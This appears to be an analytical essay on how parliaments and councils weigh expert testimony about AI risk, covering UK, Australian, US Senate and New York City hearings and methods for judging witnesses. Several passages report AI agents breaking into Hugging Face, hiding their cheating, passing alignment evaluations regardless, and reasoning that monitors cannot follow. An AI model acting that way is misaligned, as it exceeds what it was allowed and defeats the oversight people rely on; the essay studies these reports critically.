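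Hickok and Rotenberg also think that closed meetings helped defeat AI legislation, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. This is harder to accept, since Blumenthal held public hearings with many famous witnesses in the same period and his proposals didn't become law either. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg's complaint about the missing record is stronger, and would be valid even if Congress had passed every bill.

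There is a reasonable case for closed meetings. A senator who doesn't know what an AI model is can ask without being embarrassed on television, and an executive may admit a weakness that the company's lawyers would remove from a public statement. Members also have less reason to make speeches without cameras. Ban and colleagues observe that the public nature of hearings encourages members to use them strategically, so members may learn more in a closed meeting. Some information, such as how to make a pathogen, should stay private anyway.

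But a private meeting is useless to outsiders as evidence of agreement, even if it teaches senators a great deal. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that he had asked everyone in the room whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand. His account may be accurate, but the question was so broad that someone who wanted a licence for every large AI model and someone who wanted a small research grant could both have raised a hand. The public also has no way to check whether anyone in the forum qualified their answer, whereas anyone who doubted Blumenthal's "all of you agree" in July could look up Bengio's reply.

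## How committees turn testimony into findings

A transcript lets anyone check what a witness said, but few people read transcripts. Ministers, journalists and other legislators mostly rely on the committee's report, which condenses many hours of testimony and hundreds of pages of written evidence into a few numbered conclusions.

### From transcript to report

In the British Parliament, a committee's staff review the evidence and prepare a draft for the chair. Members then discuss the draft, propose changes and vote where they can't agree. The staff do much of the work. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) names three staff members for an inquiry with 41 witnesses and over 900 pages of written evidence. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge helped them as a specialist adviser. When the House debated the report,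 a committee member, Lord Kamall, thanked the staff for their work "in writing the report", according to the official record, Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

Committees have procedures for recording disagreement among their own members. A British committee publishes a single report, but its minutes list any amendments and votes. An Australian Senate committee prints dissenting reports in the same volume as the main one. Neither has an equivalent procedure for witnesses, so their disagreements appear in the report only if the drafters choose to describe them.

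Suppose 12 of 41 witnesses discuss a danger. Seven think it unlikely, four think it likely and one won't guess. The committee could truthfully write that most of its evidence on the danger suggests it is unlikely. Readers would not learn that this majority was seven people, that four disagreed, or that 29 never mentioned the subject. They also would not learn whether the seven had run experiments or were guessing.

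### Four phrases and their footnotes

The Lords committee gave footnotes for its general statements about the evidence, so readers can see some of what lies behind them.

| What the committee wrote | What its footnote cites |
|---|---|
| "Our evidence was clear" that AI language models will at first mainly enhance existing malicious activity | Three oral witnesses, three regulators, two institutes and a government paper |
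| "The majority of our evidence suggests" that catastrophes are less likely within three years | Two questions from one oral session, three AI developers, a government department and the Royal Academy of Engineering |
| "We heard widespread concern" about AI models spreading uncontrollably | One oral witness, three written submissions and a magazine article |
| "Several stakeholders" think that worry about existential risk is a distraction | A lawyer, a venture capital firm and a company |

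A footnote may give only examples, so each statement could have more support than the table shows. But the committee refers to "the majority" without giving a count. Its footnote for that claim cites five written submissions, while the submissions' reference numbers run to at least 114. Three of the five came from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, although the same chapter warns that some organisations may have an interest in "emphasising or downplaying risk". The footnote also gives OpenAI's submission a different reference number from the one used elsewhere in the report, so a reader checking it may open the wrong document.

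The committee's claim about catastrophes is firmer in its conclusions than in the body of the chapter. In the body, the committee writes that the evidence suggests catastrophes are "less likely" within three years, but in the numbered conclusion it calls them "not likely" and no longer mentions a majority.

The definition of a catastrophe also changed between the chapter and its conclusion. The chapter defines it as over 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" more than £10 billion in damage. The conclusion refers to thousands of British deaths *and* tens of billions in damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody and cost £30 billion would be a catastrophe under the first wording but not under the second. The change may not have been deliberate, since drafters shorten sentences and "and/or" is clumsy. But a minister who read only the conclusion would understand catastrophe more narrowly than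 the chapter defines it.

### How the Lords handled extinction

The committee's inquiry covered large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, over the following three years. The committee still gave existential risk its own section, where it first calls the idea "highly disputed" and soon says there is "no consensus" about its long-term likelihood.

It then quotes two scientists who had answered the same question in the same session. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell, who had appeared before the US Senate that July, thought such models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said that current systems were unable to make and carry out long-term plans, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years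 to fix such shortcomings.

These statements are less opposed than they look. Blunsom was talking about language models, and Russell agreed that they would not become superintelligent by themselves. Russell was worried about later systems that might include them, and the passage doesn't give Blunsom's view of those systems.

The committee also cites some surveys second-hand, from a government paper. Some gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, while others found it unlikely. The committee also cites Oxford researchers who thought current capabilities "meaningfully different" from those that existential risk would require, and a Microsoft policy director who expected AI safety to mature. It then draws its own judgement from this evidence.

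| Where | What it says about existential risk |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | There is a "remote chance" that it materialises, almost certainly not within three years, and "highly likely" not within a decade |
| Numbered conclusion | The same two time limits, but no "remote chance", and a hope that concern will decline |
| Executive summary | Concerns "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers" |

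None of the witnesses quoted in the section gave a probability of extinction, so the probability wording is the committee's. The surveys may explain the ten-year limit. If existential risk requires human-level AI, and there is only a 10% chance of that by 2035, then extinction by 2034 must be unlikely. But the committee doesn't spell out this argument or explain why its confidence about the next ten years should outweigh Russell's uncertainty about the next 20.

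British intelligence analysts give the same phrases fixed meanings. "Remote chance" means at most about 5%, "highly likely" roughly 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%. The committee attaches no numbers to its wording, which would be inconsistent on this scale. If extinction is 80 to 90% likely not to happen within a decade, there is a 10 to 20% chance that it will. The chance that it ever happens must be at least that high, so it can't be remote.

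On the official scale, the ten-year judgement is compatible with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which newspapers reported in 2026 as an alarming claim. The peers may have used the words loosely, though, and meant something well below 10%.

The word "exaggerated" appears in the summary but not in the section on existential risk. That section describes a disputed likelihood, a remote chance and a duty to "monitor all eventualities", which do not add up to exaggeration. To call the concern exaggerated, the committee would have to say how large it is and how large it ought to be, and it does neither. Leach found that senators often dropped witnesses' qualifications, and here the committee left its own out of the summary, the part of the report busy readers are most likely to see.

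### What has happened since

The committee published its judgement on 2 February 2024, so the three-year period ends in February 2027 and the ten-year period in 2034. By early December 2026, 34 months later, Britain had had no known AI disaster on the scale the committee defined, so its short-term forecast has held up so far.

Some of the reasons for the committee's confidence have weakened. It described AI agents that roam the internet and carry out sophisticated attacks partly on their own, and noted recent research suggesting that they did not yet exist. About two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Russell had pointed to the lack of long-term planning, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes current models as solving complex problems with many steps independently. Anyone who quotes the ten-year judgement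 today should give its date, because it rests partly on limitations that AI systems had at the start of 2024. These developments do not show that extinction is likely by 2034.

The government replied in May 2024, and the House of Lords debated the report that November. According to Hansard, one peer congratulated the committee and then used its list of risks, "from minor through to catastrophic", to explain their deep worry about the speed of development. The committee itself had wanted the government to pay more attention to opportunities. Either side of a debate can cite a report that has both reassuring and alarming passages.

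In January 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a member of the Lords urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity". A minister dismissed a call for an international moratorium that month, so the 2024 report had not settled the matter even in the House that produced it.

### Two other committees

A committee can *weigh* its witnesses by explaining why it believed some more than others, *count* them by reporting how many held each view, or only *quote* them. The Lords committee came closest to weighing them when it considered extinction. It set out conflicting evidence and reached a judgement, but didn't explain whose evidence decided it. On catastrophe, it claimed a majority without giving a count.

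The Australian Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence had a different task, which *Chapter 1* of its 2024 report describes as studying the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of AI in Australia. The examples of risks in its terms of reference were "bias, discrimination and error", so it was mainly investigating the first of the five claims, that AI already does some harm. A lack of discussion of extinction in such an inquiry would not be evidence that Australian experts dismiss the risk.

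Australian Senate reports usually summarise and quote submissions under each heading, then give a "committee view". The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) mostly quotes witnesses, and its first recommendation comes at paragraph 172 of the second chapter. That recommendation is to introduce a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI, and the third is to include general-purpose models in the list of such uses. The format makes it easy to see what individual witnesses said, but readers have to work out how common each view was.

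Disagreement among the senators is much easier to find than disagreement among the experts. Cyber Daily's *Select Committee on Adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024) reports that the 222-page report includes dissenting opinions from two senators of the conservative Coalition, and additional comments from the Greens and an independent. Finding experts who disagreed would mean going back to the submissions.

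Press coverage can simplify matters further. Muscat (2024), in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*, opens by reporting that AI can cause "catastrophic harm", according to the inquiry. The sentence doesn't identify who used the quoted phrase, so a reader can't tell whether the senators reached this view themselves or repeated a witness. The difference matters to anyone who cites it as a parliamentary finding. The Australian Government (2026) published its response in March 2026, 16 months after the report.

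Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, made a much bolder recommendation, calling for a law that would ban the development of very powerful AI systems, "such as Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence", where they risk widespread and very serious harm. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on ten oral sessions and over 70 written submissions, and focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that ten members were present when the committee agreed the text on 9 September. The text contained 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations.

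The proposed ban covers only systems that "risk causing" serious harm, including those with "the capacity to evade effective human control", but it doesn't say how probable such harm is. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that the impact of AI is "hard to accurately predict". One can consistently call for a ban as a precaution while uncertain about the danger. But the ban is a policy judgement, the fifth of the five claims, and a campaigner who presented it as a finding that superintelligence will probably escape control would be misreporting it.

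The committee gives the number of its sessions and submissions, but its summary is mostly quotation. It says it "heard clear evidence" of novel and serious risks to human rights, and it closes with a line from "one witness", not named there, about what kind of growth is worth having. That line is a slogan about values, so it wouldn't prove anything even if the witness were named.

On one question, readers can see that the committee rejected an important witness's view. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, said that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee concluded instead that existing law is not fit for purpose. It may well have been right, since a regulator has some reason to defend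 its own powers and the committee was looking at more than privacy.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Professors Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy together about the more distant future. Mollick studies how people use AI at work, and Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. According to the transcript, the chair hoped they would "help us gaze into the future". Hearing two such different witnesses is more informative than hearing two who agree, but it can't show where most experts stand.

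Experts can also influence an inquiry without appearing before it. Alton (2025), in *Joint committee on human rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, says that he quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Stephen Hawking on existential threats while chairing the inquiry. Hawking, a physicist, died in 2018, so the committee could not have asked him whether he still held that view or how it applied to later systems.

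The government had two months to reply to the Joint Committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments.

### When politicians cite the experts

Politicians who quote experts in a speech don't need colleagues to approve the wording. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the US Senate that AI was a national emergency and demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. According to AP, he said that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say we cannot control the technology. He went further in a post on X the same day, quoted in Phillips (2026), claiming that AI's creators, "who have been working on it for decades", say it has "a significant chance of eliminating our species".

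The two versions make different claims, so they need separate checks. The post is about extinction, and the people who best fit its description are the Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The table adds two company leaders whose warnings AP reports in its article on the debate in Congress.

| Person | What they have said | Does it support the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | A 10 to 20% chance of extinction within three decades, among other figures | Yes, if 10% counts as significant |
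| Yoshua Bengio | About a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" | Partly, since a catastrophe need not be extinction |
| Yann LeCun | Fear of AI taking over is "preposterously ridiculous" | No |
| Dario Amodei | A 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" | Partly, for the same reason as Bengio |
| Elon Musk | AI could lead to "civilization destruction" | Partly, since he gives no probability there |

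Sanders's post therefore describes Hinton's view fairly but overstates what "the creators" believe as a group. "Some of the creators" would have been accurate, and it would have weakened his point very little, because a one in ten chance of extinction would be alarming even if only one of the three believed it. He could also have cited the AI Impacts surveys, though their questions covered other outcomes besides extinction.

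The sentence from the speech is better supported, since Sanders said "many" and the UN panel reached similar findings on control. But "we cannot control" is stronger than the panel's statement that science can't *guarantee* control, because engineers control many systems without being able to guarantee that they always will.

Experts sometimes make the same kind of change when they report one another's views. Russell told AP that the companies are telling everyone there is "a good chance that human life ends" if they succeed in building superintelligence. He may be summarising several statements, some of them private, but his wording is stronger than Amodei's "really, really badly", which could include a future where people survive under a permanent dictatorship.

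Politicians who play down the danger can also appeal to experts. The Lords committee did so in 2024, when it quoted Blunsom and others before concluding that concerns about existential risk were exaggerated. But Blunsom had spoken only of large language models. The committee turned a narrow statement into a broad one, much as Sanders turned the opinions of some AI creators into the opinion of all of them. The committee did print Russell's view alongside Blunsom's, whereas Sanders's short post on X doesn't include LeCun's.

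A politician can also oppose restrictions without discussing how likely extinction is. The minister who dismissed the proposed moratorium in January 2026 argued that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). This argument is about Britain's position among other countries, so a survey of AI researchers could not refute it.

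### Shared alarm and a divided Congress

Expert alarm gave Congress reason to pass a law in September 2026, but alarm alone is not enough to produce one. Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and feared that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk supported him, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. These company leaders were speaking publicly, not answering a committee's questions, but some of them had given similar warnings as witnesses.

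Two days after the essay appeared, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the apparent agreement among chief executives hid a lack of agreement among legislators. House Speaker Mike Johnson was playing down his own role and favoured a "partnership" with AI companies. Members of both parties were negotiating in the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI was the most supportive of those talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the outcome would let the industry police itself.

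The alarmed companies therefore disagreed as soon as they had specific negotiations to judge. They could share a belief about the danger and still differ on who should inspect AI models, what the inspectors could forbid and which companies would bear the cost. Legislators also have to consider jobs, competition with China and their own voters, and they can't settle these questions with testimony that AI might escape control.

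By December, the Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress and wanted to pass safeguards, and some Republicans had joined them in proposals to slow AI down. The public seemed receptive, since 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast. Yet AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Members had not agreed whether federal rules should override state rules, or even whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI. Sanders's bill to create a cabinet-level department to carry out the pause and the ban had not advanced out of committee.

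## How much weight a witness deserves

Legislators who want to rely on a witness's testimony have to decide how much to believe it, and that can change from one sentence to the next.

Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, told the New York City Council on 5 October how he had tried to stop a contract between Google and the Pentagon. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Hassabis passed the proposals to two policy executives, and that Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating them. Turner also puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". His account of the contract deserves more weight than this estimate because he took part in the events he described, while his job gave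 him no comparable knowledge of the future.

### Observations, forecasts and reports about colleagues

An observation is something the witness saw or did. Its value depends on whether the witness was in a position to know, remembers correctly and is honest. Other people can often check it. Hassabis, for instance, could confirm or deny that he received the 25 pages. But Turner's account describes how one company handled one contract, so even if it is entirely accurate, it has little bearing on whether humans will lose control of AI.

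An honest witness with a good memory may describe today's AI systems perfectly and still misjudge what will happen when they improve. Grace's team conceded that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, and working at a frontier company doesn't obviously make them better at it. But insiders learn about unreleased models before anyone else, so their forecasts for the next year or two deserve more weight than their forecasts for the century.

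Witnesses also report what their colleagues believe. The reliability of such a report depends on how representative those colleagues are and how well the witness understood them.

People easily extend a witness's credibility on one subject to another. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". This is good evidence because he had recently worked there. He also said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". Headlines about the hearing called the speakers "insiders", but his experience inside the companies supports his claims about code much more than his prediction about humanity's future.

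Some witnesses report facts they established after the event. Chris Painter, the president of METR, described the Hugging Face incident to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Painter was not watching at the time, but other investigators could recheck the records behind his numbers if OpenAI let them. METR's own access was limited to one of several incidents and six days on the premises, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who testified beside Painter (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

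### Goldman's tests

*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, a 2001 paper by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson, or "novice", could use to choose between two experts who disagree.

1. The arguments that the experts offer, including their replies to each other.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What people who are qualified to judge experts think of them, which covers degrees, prizes and professional standing.
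4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

The arguments are hard for a novice to judge, because a novice usually can't tell whether a technical premise is true. Goldman thinks a novice can still notice when one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other has no reply, though he warns that quick and fluent speakers may only appear to be winning. This test also requires both experts to be present. In the accounts of the New York and Senate hearings, nobody argued against Coxon, Turner or Kokotajlo that humans will keep control of AI, so committee members had no exchange to judge.

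Professional standing settles little in this debate, since Hinton and LeCun have won the same prize and disagree. It is more useful for excluding people with no relevant knowledge.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has. A claim that only specialists can assess today may be checkable by anyone later. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can see on the day whether the astronomer was right.

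Kokotajlo's main forecast to the Senate will allow this kind of check. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. For some years, researchers have been able to follow much of what an AI model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. He also told senators that this period seemed to be ending, as he had predicted. If he is right, he deserves more credence on the next few years of AI engineering. Extending that credence to human extinction would take a further argument, because forecasts of very rare events are hard to score.

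### Interest in both directions

People who want to discredit a witness often start with money, and almost every witness on AI has some interest to point to.

Company staff have reasons to sound reassuring. Before the New York hearing, an OpenAI executive wrote to the council that the company tests models for dangerous capabilities and monitors for safeguard failures, as CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports. The letter may well be accurate, but a company with mediocre tests would probably send much the same one, so it does little to help a council member judge how good the tests are.

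Former staff no longer depend on their employer's goodwill, but they may be angry with the employer, and they have a reason to defend their decision to leave. Turner left Google over the Pentagon contract and told the council he had felt ashamed of working there. Someone who resigns in protest may also start a new career in which the protest helps them. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that studies the developments he warns about.

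Campaigners are the easiest to assess, because they announce their position. Their organisations depend on donors who share it, and they would probably lose their jobs if they changed their minds. Academics can have less visible ties. Technology companies fund much of the university research on AI. Open Philanthropy helped to launch Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley in 2016, and also paid for the AI Impacts survey.

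Some witnesses sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for what he calls scheming, meaning that they knowingly deceive people in pursuit of their own goals. He recommended stronger monitoring to the Senate. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), his account of the testimony, appears on a company website that also promotes Watcher, an Apollo product. His recommendation may still be excellent, since people who think a problem is serious often build products to solve it. A senator should get a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell such a product.

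A witness who speaks against their own interest seems more credible. American courts apply a version of this idea. They usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception when the original speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to that speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. By his own account, Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, a choice that is hard to explain by greed. The company later said it would not take back departing employees' shares.

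The legal exception rests on what the speaker believed. A warning that goes against the speaker's own interests is strong evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence of accuracy, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. When experts disagree about AI, their sincerity is rarely the main question.

The usual reply is that warnings can also serve a company's interests. They make its product look powerful, as the sceptics in the AFP report argued, and they may lead to rules that a rich company can afford to follow but a small competitor can't. The extreme form of this is what economists call regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator.

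OpenAI's conduct in court gives the reply some support. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI and named Russell as an expert witness, the company asked the court to exclude Russell as a "prominent AI doomer" with "alarmist" views, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of a double standard. OpenAI could answer that a danger may deserve global attention and still be irrelevant to a dispute about the company's founding promises. But the episode suggests that what a company says about extinction varies with what it needs at the time.

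A likelihood ratio makes this disagreement more precise. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose public warnings invite regulation, so an executive would issue one with a probability of 30% if the danger were real and 5% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 6, and the warning is strong evidence of danger. Now suppose that warnings also attract investors and recruits, so the probabilities are 40% and 30%. The ratio falls to 1.3, and the same warning is very little evidence. These numbers are invented, and the real ones probably differ between executives.

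A company's conduct can help to separate the two cases. Kokotajlo proposed a test to the Senate, citing estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggesting that they reduce that to something like 10%. He argued that if companies did slow down, measurable progress towards automated research would slow too, and outsiders could tell that the calls for caution were not a cover for capture. An insincere company would be less likely to back its warnings with a visible sacrifice.

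The same reasoning applies to witnesses who could profit from alarm and decline to spread it. Kurt Gaudette is a senior vice president at Dragos, which provides cybersecurity for industrial plants, so his company benefits when utilities are frightened. He told the Senate that AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial control systems, though it made attacks faster and easier. He also said that an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Including these points makes his account of the threat more credible.

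### The arithmetic of agreement

Likelihood ratios also show how much several witnesses should change a listener's mind. Suppose a council member thinks a claim about AI has a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. A witness then supports the claim, and the likelihood ratio of that testimony is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%.

If two more witnesses of the same quality independently reach the same view, each multiplies the odds by 3 again. The odds become 27 to 19, a probability of about 59%, so three modest pieces of evidence have made an unlikely claim probable.

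If the second and third witnesses merely repeat the first, or if all three rely on one source, their testimony counts as only one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 14%. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers would agree with him whether he was right or wrong.

Most real cases are in between, and the intermediate results are worse than intuition suggests. The table assumes that each witness has a 60% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for witnesses on AI risk.

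| How three agreeing witnesses reached their view | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 27 | 59% |
| 10% chance that all rely on one source | 9.4 | 33% |
| 50% chance that all rely on one source | 3.9 | 17% |
| Certainly from one source | 3 | 14% |
| The organiser would have found them whether or not the claim is true | 1 | 5% |

A one-in-ten chance that the witnesses share a source cuts the apparent ratio by more than half. If the claim is false, three independent witnesses will all support it 0.8% of the time (0.2 cubed), while three who share a source will all support it 20% of the time. When all three support a false claim, a shared mistake is therefore the more likely explanation, even though the initial chance of a shared source was only one in ten.

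The last row applies whenever an organiser picks witnesses for their known opinions. AI researchers' opinions vary so widely that a chair would be equally likely to find three worried ones whether AI was about to escape control or never would, so the number of worried witnesses is not evidence either way. Anything else they present still counts. Painter's figures on the Hugging Face agents are just as informative even if the chair invited him because he was worried.

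A witness whose denial is three times as probable if the claim is false exactly cancels one supporter whose testimony is equally strong evidence for it. Members may therefore assign the claim a much higher probability after hearing a panel without a dissenter than after hearing a panel with one, and the difference may come entirely from who was invited.

Statisticians have a related formula for large groups. If every opinion in a group of *n* has the same correlation *r* with every other, their average is as reliable as the average of

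*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent opinions. The average of *n* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single estimate, and the correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. With 350 opinions, roughly the number of names on the extinction statement at its launch, and an illustrative *r* of 0.3, the denominator is 105.7. The 350 opinions count as about 3.3.

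Adding more names would barely raise the total. As *n* grows, the total approaches 1/*r*, so with this correlation no list could count as more than 3.33 independent opinions. The 31,810 names on the pause letter would add about 0.02 to the total for the first 350. But the total depends heavily on *r*, and if *r* were 0.05, the 350 opinions would count as about 19 independent ones.

Correlation here means a tendency to make the same errors. Experts who agree because they each reached the truth independently are not correlated in this sense, and discounting them would be a mistake. The formula is only a guide, because it applies to numerical estimates and a signature isn't one. But it suggests that a committee would learn more from one additional expert with different training and funding than from another hundred from the same circle.

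### New York, 5 October 2026

The New York hearing was unusually large. Council speaker Julie Menin called it to consider ten bills on AI, and all 51 members could attend. The schedule had 14 panels with dozens of speakers, according to the Wall Street Journal's Dugan. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reports that it lasted nearly ten hours. Most press coverage focused on the three former employees and one panel of company staff, so people who followed the hearing through the news heard only a small part of it.

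Coxon came voluntarily and in person. Turner and Kokotajlo testified remotely under subpoena, which is rare for the council. The subpoenas compelled them to appear but didn't make their opinions any less predictable. Turner had published an essay in July on why he left Google, Kokotajlo had testified in the Senate five days earlier, and Coxon's resignation had been in the news for a month. The council had good reason to expect all three to be alarmed, so their agreement belongs close to the last row of the table.

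They also agreed less than the headlines implied, because their best-known forecasts are about different events.

| Witness | What he knows at first hand | What he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI writes most of the code, and staff check it less carefully | Loss of control is more likely than not "on the current path", and could end in extinction |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | How OpenAI worked while he was a forecaster there | A 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 |
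| Alex Turner | How Google DeepMind handled his objections to a contract | A chance of about one in three that AI takes over |

Coxon's forecast assumes that companies and governments don't change course, and the reports of the hearing give no date for his forecast or Turner's. All three forecasts could be right, but one could also be right while another is wrong. For example, automated AI research might arrive in 2028 without anybody losing control of it.

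The first-hand testimony is the better part, and the council would have learned less from another forecast. In a published statement that Kokotajlo read to the Senate, Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, supports what Coxon said about code. Selsam writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". He is describing his own conduct, and it does him no credit. He also works for a different company from the one Coxon had just left, so their accounts are probably close to independent. Together they are decent evidence that human checks on AI-written code have weakened at two frontier companies.

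Kokotajlo's example of failed safety tests was less direct. He said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which test whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. He left OpenAI long before the incident, so he must have learned this from others. In the Senate he had qualified the same point with "apparently", which is missing from the remark Gioino quotes.

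#### The companies' answers

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Menin said Meta had confirmed in late September, but the other three agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them.

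All four testified under oath. An oath increases the penalty for lying about a fact, but it has little effect on a forecast, because nobody can prove that a witness who says "I don't know" had a number in mind.

Menin asked them to quantify the risk in the worst case. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) gives the fullest version of the reply from OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer. She said "I don't know", then argued that the exact percentage doesn't matter. Menin called this "flippant at best" and concluded that "no company here" could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic.

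The missing figure is weak evidence about the size of the risk. A policy director would avoid giving one whether the company privately put the risk at 20%, because that number would lead every news report, or at 0.01%, because a critic would ask where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that "I don't know" is the only defensible answer. Menin had better grounds for concern if the companies have no method for judging whether a model is safe enough to train. Dwyer said that OpenAI should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. A council member could have asked to see that case for the company's latest model, and the answer would have been much more informative than a percentage.

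The choice of representatives also limited what the council could find out. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. When asked about this, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason. If the report is accurate, employees who fear dismissal will stay silent, and the council will hear mainly from people who have already left.

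#### The absent company

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend the first hearing despite a subpoena, which Stan (2026) had reported a week earlier in *'These firms owe it to the public'*. The company wrote that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. After the council threatened to ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena, SpaceXAI sent representatives to a second hearing on 16 October. Menin called their testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

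A company's absence from a hearing does not show that its models are dangerous. The company may doubt that a city council has authority over it, or may expect a hostile reception, and either reason would apply whether its models were safe or dangerous. The absence does show reluctance to answer questions in public. That is relevant to whether voluntary disclosure can work, a question on which several of the council's bills depend.

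### Two Senate meetings in September

The hearing of 30 September was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", so its organisers treated the existence of rogue AI as settled, which was reasonable after the Hugging Face incident. Senator Josh Hawley chaired the hearing and said that Sam Altman had declined an invitation. The five witnesses were Painter, Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo, Gaudette and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University. None of them worked for a frontier company.

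This panel was more varied than the three former employees in New York. Gaudette knew about attacks on utilities, and Ohm discussed who should be liable when an AI agent causes damage, which required no opinion on extinction. Krishnan (2026) notes in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter's organisation works with AI companies to study their models. Needing continued access would give him a reason to be gentle with them, so his account of agents that spent days trying to hide their cheating is more credible.

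A senator asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people can't reliably follow, and he replied, "Minus 12 months." He meant that researchers studying one OpenAI model the year before had already seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people couldn't fully understand. Others can check this observation by looking at the model's output, but his warning that "next time, we may not be so lucky" is a forecast.

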